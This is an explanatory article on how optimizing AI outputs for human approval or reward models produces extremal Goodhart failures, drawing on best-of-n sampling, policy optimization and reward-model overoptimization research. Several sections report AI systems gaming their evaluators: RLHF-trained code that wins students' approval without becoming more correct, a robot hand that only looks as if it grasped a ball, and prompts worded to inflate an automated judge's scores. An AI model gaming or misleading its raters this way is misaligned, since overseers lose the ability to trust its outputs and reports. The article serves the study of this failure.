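# How optimizing for human approval pushes AI outputs beyond what raters can judge

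## Human approval as a measure of quality, and how extreme scores break it

Developers usually tune AI assistants on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. The developers then train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model until its answers score well under the second model. This is sensible for ordinary answers, because people's preferences among them follow quality fairly closely. But searching for the highest possible score produces answers that are far from ordinary, and raters who judged the ordinary ones well may judge these badly. Researchers call this failure extremal Goodhart, and it can happen even if neither the system nor its developers intend to deceive anyone.

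### Quality, approval and predicted approval

The phrase "what users want" conflates three quantities that can differ. Quality is how good an output is for the person it serves, whether or not anyone notices. Human approval is the rating or preference a person gives an output after looking at it. A reward model score comes from a model that developers train on human comparisons to predict which output people will prefer.

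In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured correctness, human approval and training reward separately in an experiment on programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every automatic test that came with the problem, 34 on average, which people had written without a time limit. Approval came from ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers lacked enough human evaluations to build a reward model for training, so they wrote a rule to imitate one. Evaluators in a pilot study had tried about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its verdicts correlated with the students' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another, while actual correctness correlated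 with the students' verdicts at only 0.49. The rule thus imitated the students well, including their weaknesses as evaluators.

A proxy is the score that optimization raises in place of quality, which may be human approval itself or a reward model's prediction of it. Using a reward model adds a second source of error, because its prediction can differ from actual approval, just as approval can differ from quality.

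The reward model may overrate an output that people would reject. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarization system that was rewarded for word overlap with reference summaries and produced barely readable summaries. Anyone who reads such a summary rejects it, which limits the harm. People may also overrate the output themselves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it had grasped a ball. Wen and colleagues consider this second failure more harmful because the human check fails along with the score. They also think it is harder for a system to reach, since the system trains against the reward model rather than against people directly, and a trick that works on the reward model must also work on people. It often does, because the reward model learned from people and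 inherits their errors in judgment.

Wen and colleagues point out that earlier research concentrated on the gap between reward models and human judgement. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which they treated as the ground truth, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They name the gap between people's labels and what people actually intend as the main thing their set-up fails to capture. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of the subject, also concedes that human preferences can miss what matters and sets the issue aside. Findings from such set-ups need further argument before they can be applied to people's own judgement.

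### Goodhart's law and its extremal form

Both breaks are examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for luck or noise in the score. In extremal Goodhart, selecting for the score leads to conditions where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, whoever uses the measure intervenes in the system, and the intervention breaks the link between score and goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the collapse.

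Height and basketball show how regressional and extremal Goodhart differ. Taller people play better on average, though the best player in the world is not the tallest. A coach who knows only the candidates' heights should still take the tallest one, who may disappoint but has the best odds. In the regressional case, height is an imperfect measure from the start and becomes no worse at the upper end. For this reason, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of an earlier version of the scheme, disputes that regressional Goodhart belongs under the law at all. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), illustrates the extremal kind. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A pituitary disorder had made him that tall, and the usual connection between height and skill did not extend to him.

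In extremal Goodhart, a proxy fails because extreme scores occur under conditions unlike those in which people saw it agree with the goal. For AI outputs, the familiar range is the kinds of output on which observers have seen the rater's judgement agree with quality. The rater's judgement has no track record on outputs outside this range.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the proxy is based on a simplified model of its relation to the goal. That model is accurate enough where people made their observations, but goes wrong where the terms it leaves out grow large. In the second, a change in regime, the relation itself is different beyond some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

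Gao and colleagues give a hypothetical version for reward models, in which the longer answer in every training comparison is the better one. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, even past the length at which more text stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general pattern as a drift toward kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

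Quality can rise and then fall in this way even when the ratings contain no noise. One example is a scatter of points in which approval and quality tend to rise together, with no points outside a large circle around the centre. If we draw a moderate number of points and keep the one with the highest approval, it will have high quality too. If we draw an enormous number, the one we keep will lie at the edge of the circle, where approval is as high as the boundary permits and quality is back at its average. The correlation over the whole scatter is the same in both cases, but with that many draws it no longer matters, because the boundary determines which point has the highest approval.

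A thought experiment about cancer surgery shows why the problem is hard to avoid. An AI system learns from records of surgeons cutting out tumours, with each operation scored by how few cancerous cells remained. It then has to choose its own method. It can use a scalpel, as the surgeons did, or a laser, which removes more of the cancer. It can also dissolve the patient in acid, which removes all of it. The laser and the acid are both outside the records and both beat the surgeons' scores, so the score can't be used to tell the real advance from the catastrophe. Banning every method outside the records would prevent the catastrophe, but it would also rule out the laser and limit the system to roughly what the best surgeons already achieve.

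Distance from the familiar range also does not produce error by itself. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, observes that optimization may go far in a direction where the evaluator stays accurate, and that an evaluator may already make large errors close to the starting point. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* takes a fairly hopeful view of extremal Goodhart failures on similar grounds. It treats them as mistakes of over-optimization that outside checks could catch if people made those checks before moving further into untested areas.

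### Why no planning is needed

Choosing the output with the highest rating favors outputs the rater overrates, even if the selection rule contains no information about the rater. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, draws this point from auctions. If many bidders each bid an honest, unbiased estimate of an item's worth, the winner is likely to be someone whose estimate was too high, simply because the highest bid wins.

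Selecting outputs by their ratings can make a rare error common. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's drafts cites an impressive source that does not exist, and raters, who do not look it up, score those drafts above every honest one. A user who receives a single draft gets a false citation 1% of the time. If the operator draws a hundred drafts and delivers the one with the highest rating (best-of-n sampling), the figure rises to 63%, and with five hundred drafts it is over 99%. The increase comes entirely from the selection, since the model is the same throughout. Training that changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely (policy optimization) can have the same effect. Wahi states the general principle that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on an evaluator's mistakes, even if the optimizer does not represent those mistakes anywhere.

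A system that models its rater and tries to manipulate them is a case of adversarial Goodhart. It could search for weaknesses that chance variation would rarely reveal. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold once systems could.

### What it means for approval and quality to diverge

The claim that approval and quality diverge as optimization gets stronger can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

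On one reading, the approval gap widens, that is, the difference between what the proxy reports and the true quality, on a common scale. Wahi defines it as the average proxy score minus the average true score, and cautions that its size depends on the units and zero point of the proxy. His simplest example is a rater who adds a constant to every score:

proxy = quality + c

If every rating exceeds true quality by the same constant c, the gap may be large, but the ranking is still perfect and the top-rated output is still the best one. Subtracting the gap that existed before optimization removes this constant offset. Even a gap that widens during optimization need not mean worse outputs, because a noisy rating can rise faster than quality while both increase. An operator who relies on the ratings will then overestimate how good the system has become.

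On a stronger reading, quality itself falls as optimization strength increases, which is a downturn. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reserve the word "overoptimization" for this case, in which pushing the proxy higher strictly lowers the true reward. A lot of the evidence cited for divergence shows a different failure, in which scores rise without a fall in quality. In the programming experiment of Wen and colleagues, students' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after RLHF while correctness barely increased. Wahi reports a similar case from a production system with an automated judge. A revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, which raised the pass rate for well-aligned rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision at identifying defects.

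On the remaining reading, approval may no longer correlate with quality among the highest-scoring outputs. This is the least reliable of the three signs because, as *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* notes in passing, a correlation usually shrinks within a narrow slice of the range, even if the underlying relation holds. For example, if approval and quality are jointly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation within the top 1% by approval works out to about 0.38. Expected quality in that slice still rises with approval. A system's outputs can therefore keep improving while the gap between approval and quality widens and their correlation at the top weakens.

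A proxy's overall accuracy can also make it look sound when it isn't. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that when an operator keeps the best of 64 outputs, about half of all selections come from the top 1% of scores. An average over all outputs barely reflects how the proxy performs in that 1%. In one of their simulations, the proxy ranked outputs with an overall accuracy of 0.828, but the quality of the selected output still fell as the pool grew.

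Some researchers therefore track more than one quantity. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. It also subtracts the rescaled gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward. It sets the scale from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards move together during that period. If they have already begun to diverge by then, the scale would be distorted.

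For the person who receives the output, the fall in quality matters most. Research gives two main answers about what happens to quality as optimization strength, meaning how hard the proxy is optimized, keeps increasing. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rose and later declined, and their fitted curves imply that it would fall without limit if optimization continued indefinitely. Aouad and colleagues, using a similar set-up and more recent models, conclude that the achievable gain levels off because it is limited by the amount of preference data behind the proxy, however strong the optimization. Quality may then plateau, but this limit does not guarantee it, and they warn that optimizing the proxy beyond what the data can support risks a decline.

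## How sampling and training move outputs outside the familiar range

Best-of-n sampling and policy optimization both start with a model whose outputs are mostly ordinary, and both favour outputs that the proxy scores highly. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among outputs the original model produces, so how far it can move from ordinary outputs depends on n. Policy optimization changes the model, then samples from the changed model and repeats the process. After a long run, the model can produce outputs that the original would almost never have written.

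### Best-of-n sampling

The operator draws n independent answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The model does not change, so each new prompt starts from the same range of behaviour. OpenAI used this method with n = 64 for WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions, and reports that even n = 4 significantly increased human preference for the answers.

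Percentiles make the effect of this selection easy to calculate. Let u be the share of the model's answers to a prompt that score below a given answer, so that the top 1% begins at u = 0.99. If answers never tie, a random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The chosen answer lands below some value u only if all n draws do, and the probability of that is u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the chosen answer's percentile:

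density of u = n·u^(n−1)

A single sampled output (n = 1) is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the score distribution. When the highest-scoring of 64 samples is chosen, its percentile is usually near the top, and the chance that it falls in the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that selection multiplies an answer's original probability by this same expression. At n = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely, while one at the 90th percentile, which most people would consider good, becomes a twelfth as likely. Since u cannot exceed 1, no answer's probability grows by more than a factor of n. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general formula with the same ceiling, which also covers models that can give the same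 answer more than once. If the original model would write an answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-64 delivers it at most 64 times in a billion.

As n grows, the outcome depends on a smaller share of answers, which Gui and colleagues estimate as roughly the top 1/n of scores. If a proxy is reliable except in its top 0.1% of scores, best-of-64 returns an answer from that range about 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. An operator who tested the system at n = 64 would see little of the problem.

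Evidence about the proxy's accuracy is scarcest among the highest-scoring outputs. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) assume that a reward model is accurate on average over the original model's own outputs, because developers train it on typical ones. Gao and colleagues trained reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons, or 180,000 outputs. If those were ordinary draws, only about 180 of them would be in the top 0.1% for their prompts. About three would be in the top 1/60,000, where most of the winners come from in the largest sampling run (n = 60,000).

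### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers usually express the distance between the optimized outputs and the original ones as a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), in units called nats. To calculate it, one takes outputs from the new distribution, divides each output's new probability by its old one, and averages the natural logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-n sampling the ratio is n·u^(n−1). Under the density above, log u averages −1/n, which gives

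KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

OpenAI notes that if an operator redraws until an answer falls into a chosen subset, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that subset's original probability. Selection at 3.2 nats therefore moves the distribution as far as a filter that accepts one answer in 24.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Equally strong filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.2 | 1 answer in 24 |
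| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 answer in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1 answer in 22,000 |

Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats, so going from 3.2 to 10 nats takes more than 900 times as many draws per answer.

Many papers treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n as an equality until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is in general an upper bound. The formula is exact when outputs are continuous, so that two draws never coincide. A language model chooses from a discrete set of texts, and drawing the same text twice adds nothing to choose from. In the extreme case, a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.2 at n = 64 and grows without limit.

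The formula is usually accurate for long answers. According to Beirami and colleagues, if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a billion, that limit is 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 but about 7 nats for n = 60,000, so guaranteeing a small error at the larger n requires a much smaller δ. Any particular free-form answer of several hundred words is normally improbable enough, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch also consider the formula almost exact for language models. The limit is less useful for multiple-choice questions and one-word replies, where a single answer can have a high probability.

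A KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found large variation in answer length that their KL estimates did not reflect. A moderate KL divergence also guarantees little about quality. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a standard inequality to show that average quality can rise by at most R·√(KL/2), where R is the top of a quality scale that starts at zero. The same inequality limits how far quality can fall. But the limit equals the whole scale, and so rules nothing out, once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, which best-of-n sampling does at about n = 19.

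### Policy optimization

A training step begins much like best-of-n sampling. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. The training algorithm then compares each score with a baseline, for instance the average score of the other answers in the batch, and adjusts the model's weights:

change in weights ∝ (score − baseline) × gradient of the log probability of the answer

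Training makes answers that scored above the baseline more likely and the others less likely. Each step draws its answers from the model that the previous step updated.

Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that restrains how much the model changes at each step. PPO measures that change against a recent version of the model, so it slows the model's drift but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move. Developers often add a separate penalty on KL divergence from the original model.

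A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Small changes to each token's probability can therefore greatly change the probability of the whole answer. If training makes each token in a 300-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.1^300, or about 2.6 trillion, times as likely.

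Repetition compounds the effect. Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe a simple case in which developers train a model to produce directly what best-of-n sampling would have selected, then repeat the process with the new model. After M rounds, the model's outputs match those of a single best-of-n^M selection from the original. With only two draws per round, ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024, sixteen to best-of-65,536 (about 10 nats), and fifty to best-of-2^50, which is more than a quadrillion draws. Fifty rounds of training on pairs is feasible, although drawing a quadrillion answers to one prompt is not. The researchers built a training method on this idea and applied it to Google's Gemma models.

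The equivalence holds only if the model copies each selected distribution perfectly, and real training is less exact. Ordinary policy optimization also follows the gradient rule above instead of copying winners. Still, the simple case shows why repeated rounds can move outputs further than a single round, because one round of best-of-n selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, and the factors from successive rounds multiply together.

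During training, intermediate models write answers that the original model would not have written. A model that usually writes 200 words will occasionally write 300. Once training has made 300 words common, the new model will occasionally write 400. By then the reward model may be scoring outputs that no rater compared, and those scores determine the next update. Training reaches distant outputs most easily when scores rise at each step. If the answers in between score worse than the current ones, the updates push the model back.

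Gao and colleagues' measurements also show this accumulation. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the original model, whereas each training step builds on the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A bell curve whose centre moves by a fixed amount per step behaves the same way, because its KL divergence from the starting position is the squared shift divided by twice the variance.

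### A worked example with answer length

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Raters have seen answers of up to 300 words, and within that range longer answers really are better because they leave less out. The raters approve in proportion to length, and they keep doing so for longer answers:

approval = length/100

Quality follows the same line up to 300 words. After that, padding costs the reader one point per 100 words:

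quality = length/100, up to 300 words
quality = 6 − length/100, above 300 words

The lengths of the base model's answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, so about 98% are within the familiar range. Approval looks like an excellent proxy for quality on the base model's answers. Sriraman and Block measure a reward model's error by how often its ranking of two random outputs differs from their ranking by true quality. By that measure, approval's error here is 0.23%, and every misranked pair includes at least one answer of more than 300 words.

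Because approval rises with length, best-of-n sampling always picks the longest of the n answers. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution as (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4 standard deviations above the mean. This comes to 1.54 for n = 10, 2.50 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Multiplying by the standard deviation of 50 and adding the mean of 200 gives the mean lengths in the table. The table lists approval, quality and the gap between them for an answer of exactly that length.

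| Source of the answer (illustrative) | Mean length (words) | Answers over 300 words | Approval | Quality | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one draw | 200 | 2% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Best of 10 | 277 | 21% | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0 |
| Best of 100 | 325 | 90% | 3.25 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Best of 1,000 | 362 | nearly all | 3.62 | 2.38 | 1.24 |
| Trained model | 600 | nearly all | 6.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 |

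Going from one draw to ten raises quality as much as it raises approval. Between 10 and 100 draws, approval rises by almost half a point while quality barely moves. At 1,000 draws, quality has clearly fallen, though the answer is still better than a single draw from the base model.

The table simplifies slightly, since the chosen answers vary in length and some pass 300 words even at n = 10. The average quality of all the chosen answers is 2.69 at n = 10 and 2.73 at n = 100, with a peak of about 2.8 between 30 and 40 draws. An operator who could see quality would stop at the peak, but the approval scores don't show it because they rise with every increase in n.

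Sampling would have to continue for a long time to do much more damage. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide, puts the expected maximum of ten billion draws at about 6.45 standard deviations above the mean, which in this example is an answer of 522 words. An answer of 600 words is eight standard deviations above the mean, and the base model writes one that long about once in 1.6 quadrillion attempts.

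Training can raise the mean answer length from 200 words to about 600 in a modest number of rounds. If the developers repeatedly select the longer of two answers and the model copies the result perfectly, the mean reaches 228 words after the first round and about 600 after fifty. Progress slows because the lengths vary less after each round. If the standard deviation stayed at 50 words, each round would add another 28 words, and about fourteen rounds would be enough. The KL divergence from the original distribution would then be 400²/(2 × 50²), or 32 nats.

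The trained model's approval is three times the base model's, but its quality has dropped from 2 to 0, so users would have been better off with the base model. Yet the raters are applying the same rule they used to pick the better of two ordinary answers more than 99% of the time.

How much harm the longer answers do depends on the assumption about quality beyond 300 words. If the extra words were merely useless, quality would level off at 3 instead of falling. Sampling and training would still produce the same lengths, because both respond only to approval. The trained model's approval would still be 6, so the gap between approval and quality would still widen, to 3 points.

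## The view that quality peaks and then falls

In the answer-length example, quality fell only because padding was assumed to be harmful. Whether real reward models have similar flaws has to be tested. Researchers had often seen outputs get worse under heavy optimization, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully, in 2022, using their gold reward model. Their curves are the main evidence for the view that quality under a fixed, imperfect proxy peaks and then keeps falling as optimization continues. Theoretical work adds reasons to expect a fall regardless of the optimization method.

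### The 2022 experiment

The researchers used the setting in which OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, an early language model tuned to follow instructions. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project served as the gold standard. The researchers scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this reward model and always marked the higher-scoring answer as better. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

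They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some runs and reinforcement learning with PPO in others, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the original model's average score to 0 and measured scores in standard deviations of the gold score, so a gain of 1 means the average optimized answer scores one standard deviation above the average original answer.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the number of draws increased, while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. A single draw gave a confused passage about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. The best of ten draws by proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the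 sponge, but its gold score was −0.34.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimization strength by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. They found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the initial rise and β governs how quickly the gains erode. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers found both formulas by trying several forms, not by deriving them. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they warn that it probably fails near the starting point.

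Later theory helps to explain why the square root is the natural unit. Aouad and colleagues assume that gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An inequality from information theory then limits the gain at a KL divergence of K. For every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, a gain of at most σ√(2K), or about 1.41σd. Even with a perfect proxy, the gain therefore cannot exceed a straight line in d. The 2022 curves roughly follow such a line at first and then bend away from it.

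Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the gain is αd − βd² and its slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β. It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at β·exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

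The values α = 1 and β = 0.25 give a simple illustration for best-of-n sampling. They are round numbers, not measurements.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 | −0.49 |

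The gain peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 draws per answer. At 16 nats, or about 24 million draws, the selected answers are on average no better than a single draw, and beyond that they are worse. The curve is very flat near the top. Going from 147 draws to 1,000 reduces the gain by only 5%, so someone who stopped at 1,000 could easily mistake the peak for a plateau.

The most persuasive part of the experiment is therefore a test at much larger n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new scores well. With the illustrative coefficients, the formula gives a gain of 0.66 at that distance, easily distinguished from the 1.00 that a plateau would have given. The check for reinforcement learning was weaker because, although the researchers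 fitted the formula to results at smaller distances and compared it with those at larger ones, they had not chosen its form before collecting the later data.

### What changes with size

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, for both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, so only β varied with size.

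A small change in β can move the peak a long way. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the reinforcement learning formula puts the peak at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79. A better reward model therefore allows more optimization and a better final result, but any β above zero still produces a peak. The measured trends were roughly logarithmic in the number of parameters and ended at 3 billion, so they don't show whether β would ever reach zero.

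More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from better answers. These results don't support the plausible idea that greater capability alone makes quality fall sooner by helping a model find the proxy's flaws. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and the researchers say that a wider range could reveal a trend they missed.

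### Why the fall points to extremal Goodhart

A noisy proxy is not enough to explain a downturn. Suppose that a proxy score is quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. If V is the variance of quality and N the variance of the noise, the expected quality of an output with a given proxy score is

expected quality = average quality + (proxy score − average proxy score) × V/(V + N)

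If the noise has half the variance of quality, each extra point of proxy score brings two thirds of a point of quality. The fraction V/(V + N), where V is the variance of quality and N is the variance of the noise, is always positive, so regressional Goodhart of this kind can slow the improvement but never reverse it.

The proxy scores in the experiment grew roughly in proportion to d, so noise alone would have made the gold score grow in proportion to d too, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the difference between the two initial slopes as regressional Goodhart. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the β term, which regressional Goodhart does not explain. On this reading, β falls as reward models get larger because larger models remain accurate further from their training data.

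This attribution is plausible, but the curves alone do not establish it. The argument works by elimination and depends on assumptions about noise. The proof covers normally distributed noise and noise confined to a very small range, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with another distribution could also produce a downturn. KL divergence measures how far the answers moved from the original model's, not how much they differed from the answers the proxy was trained on.

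### Proxies that leave something out

Gao and colleagues compare the failure to a theoretical model with very similar curves, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designers specify a proxy that rewards only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing the proxy's value.

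Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the attributes at 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure than well-being. The starting values below are illustrative, and no attribute can go below zero.

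| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises utility, because the service starts with too little revenue and engagement and plenty of the other two. Past the best balance, further gains in the proxy lower utility, which ends up below its starting value even though the proxy has risen sevenfold.

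Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down at all, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could give up a little more of it, use the resources to raise a rewarded attribute and so increase the proxy. In the table the minimum is zero, which limits the damage. A loss without limit requires two further conditions:

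- Moving far enough in any direction must lead either to something impossible or to something people strongly dislike. More precisely, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, so that the situation becomes terrible before that attribute reaches its minimum.

If the first condition holds, then for any minimum level of utility, however low, one of the states that meet it has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute can fall further, the system can give up some of it to raise the proxy score above that. The highest proxy scores therefore belong to states below the minimum, and optimizing the proxy completely ends there. The argument does not depend on the method of optimization. Diminishing returns make the first condition likely. Under some technical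 assumptions, it holds if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

When a model is optimized for human approval, the omitted attributes are whatever raters fail to notice. An answer has limited length and a model has limited ability, so a more confident tone and a tidier layout can mean less fact-checking. How much harm follows depends on the second condition. An unnoticed error in a film recommendation can do only limited damage, while one in a drug dosage can do far more.

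In the model, an omitted attribute has no effect on the proxy. This is rarely true of human raters, who catch some factual errors but not all. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection of this sort from Neth, who argues that proxies sensitive to every attribute but simpler than the true goal deserve equal attention. The paper extends the theory to such proxies and identifies conditions under which some of them are still catastrophic.

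In the same paper, Cross and colleagues also prove that whenever people regard no outcome as perfect, a proxy with only one wrong value can be catastrophic. For example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People give the outcome in which both go straight a value of 0.9, two outcomes with an unnecessary turn 0.7 and 0.4, and a crash 0. A proxy can match all of these values except that it gives the crash a value of 1, and a system that maximizes this proxy will choose the crash. With twenty switches there would be more than a million possible settings, and a proxy with a single such error would agree with people on 99.9999% of them.

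The theorem shows that a proxy with a high rate of agreement can still lead to catastrophe, but it doesn't show that training on human comparisons is likely to produce a proxy with its error in the worst place.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a highly capable system can safely maximize it. The designers fix their proxy in advance, and it scores only outcomes, not how the system brings them about.

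Marklund and colleagues compare the system with two baselines. The first acts at random, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. It is useless but does little harm, so the world keeps roughly its present value. The second is very capable and pursues an arbitrary goal. It would rearrange the world in ways unrelated to what people want, and the expected value of the result is close to zero. The researchers call an expected result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two baselines.

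Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information for a proxy that keeps the expected result above the threshold:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × D

p is the probability that a capable system could bring about the easiest achievable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Formally, D is the KL divergence between two biased coin flips, one with probability equal to the safety threshold and the other with probability equal to the arbitrary goal's expected value plus half its standard deviation.

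The division by p arises because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes the system will be able to reach. If they identify only one safe outcome, the system may be unable to reach it, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of alternatives.

If, for example, the threshold is 0.5, the second probability is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 90,000 comparisons behind each main proxy in the 2022 experiment would fall far short. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might have to contain millions or billions of outcomes.

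They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designers can supply, optimizing some proxy to a limited degree beats acting at random, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Together, the two theorems reproduce the rise and fall in outline, with gains from moderate optimization and catastrophe from unlimited optimization of the same proxy. They do not establish where the peak lies.

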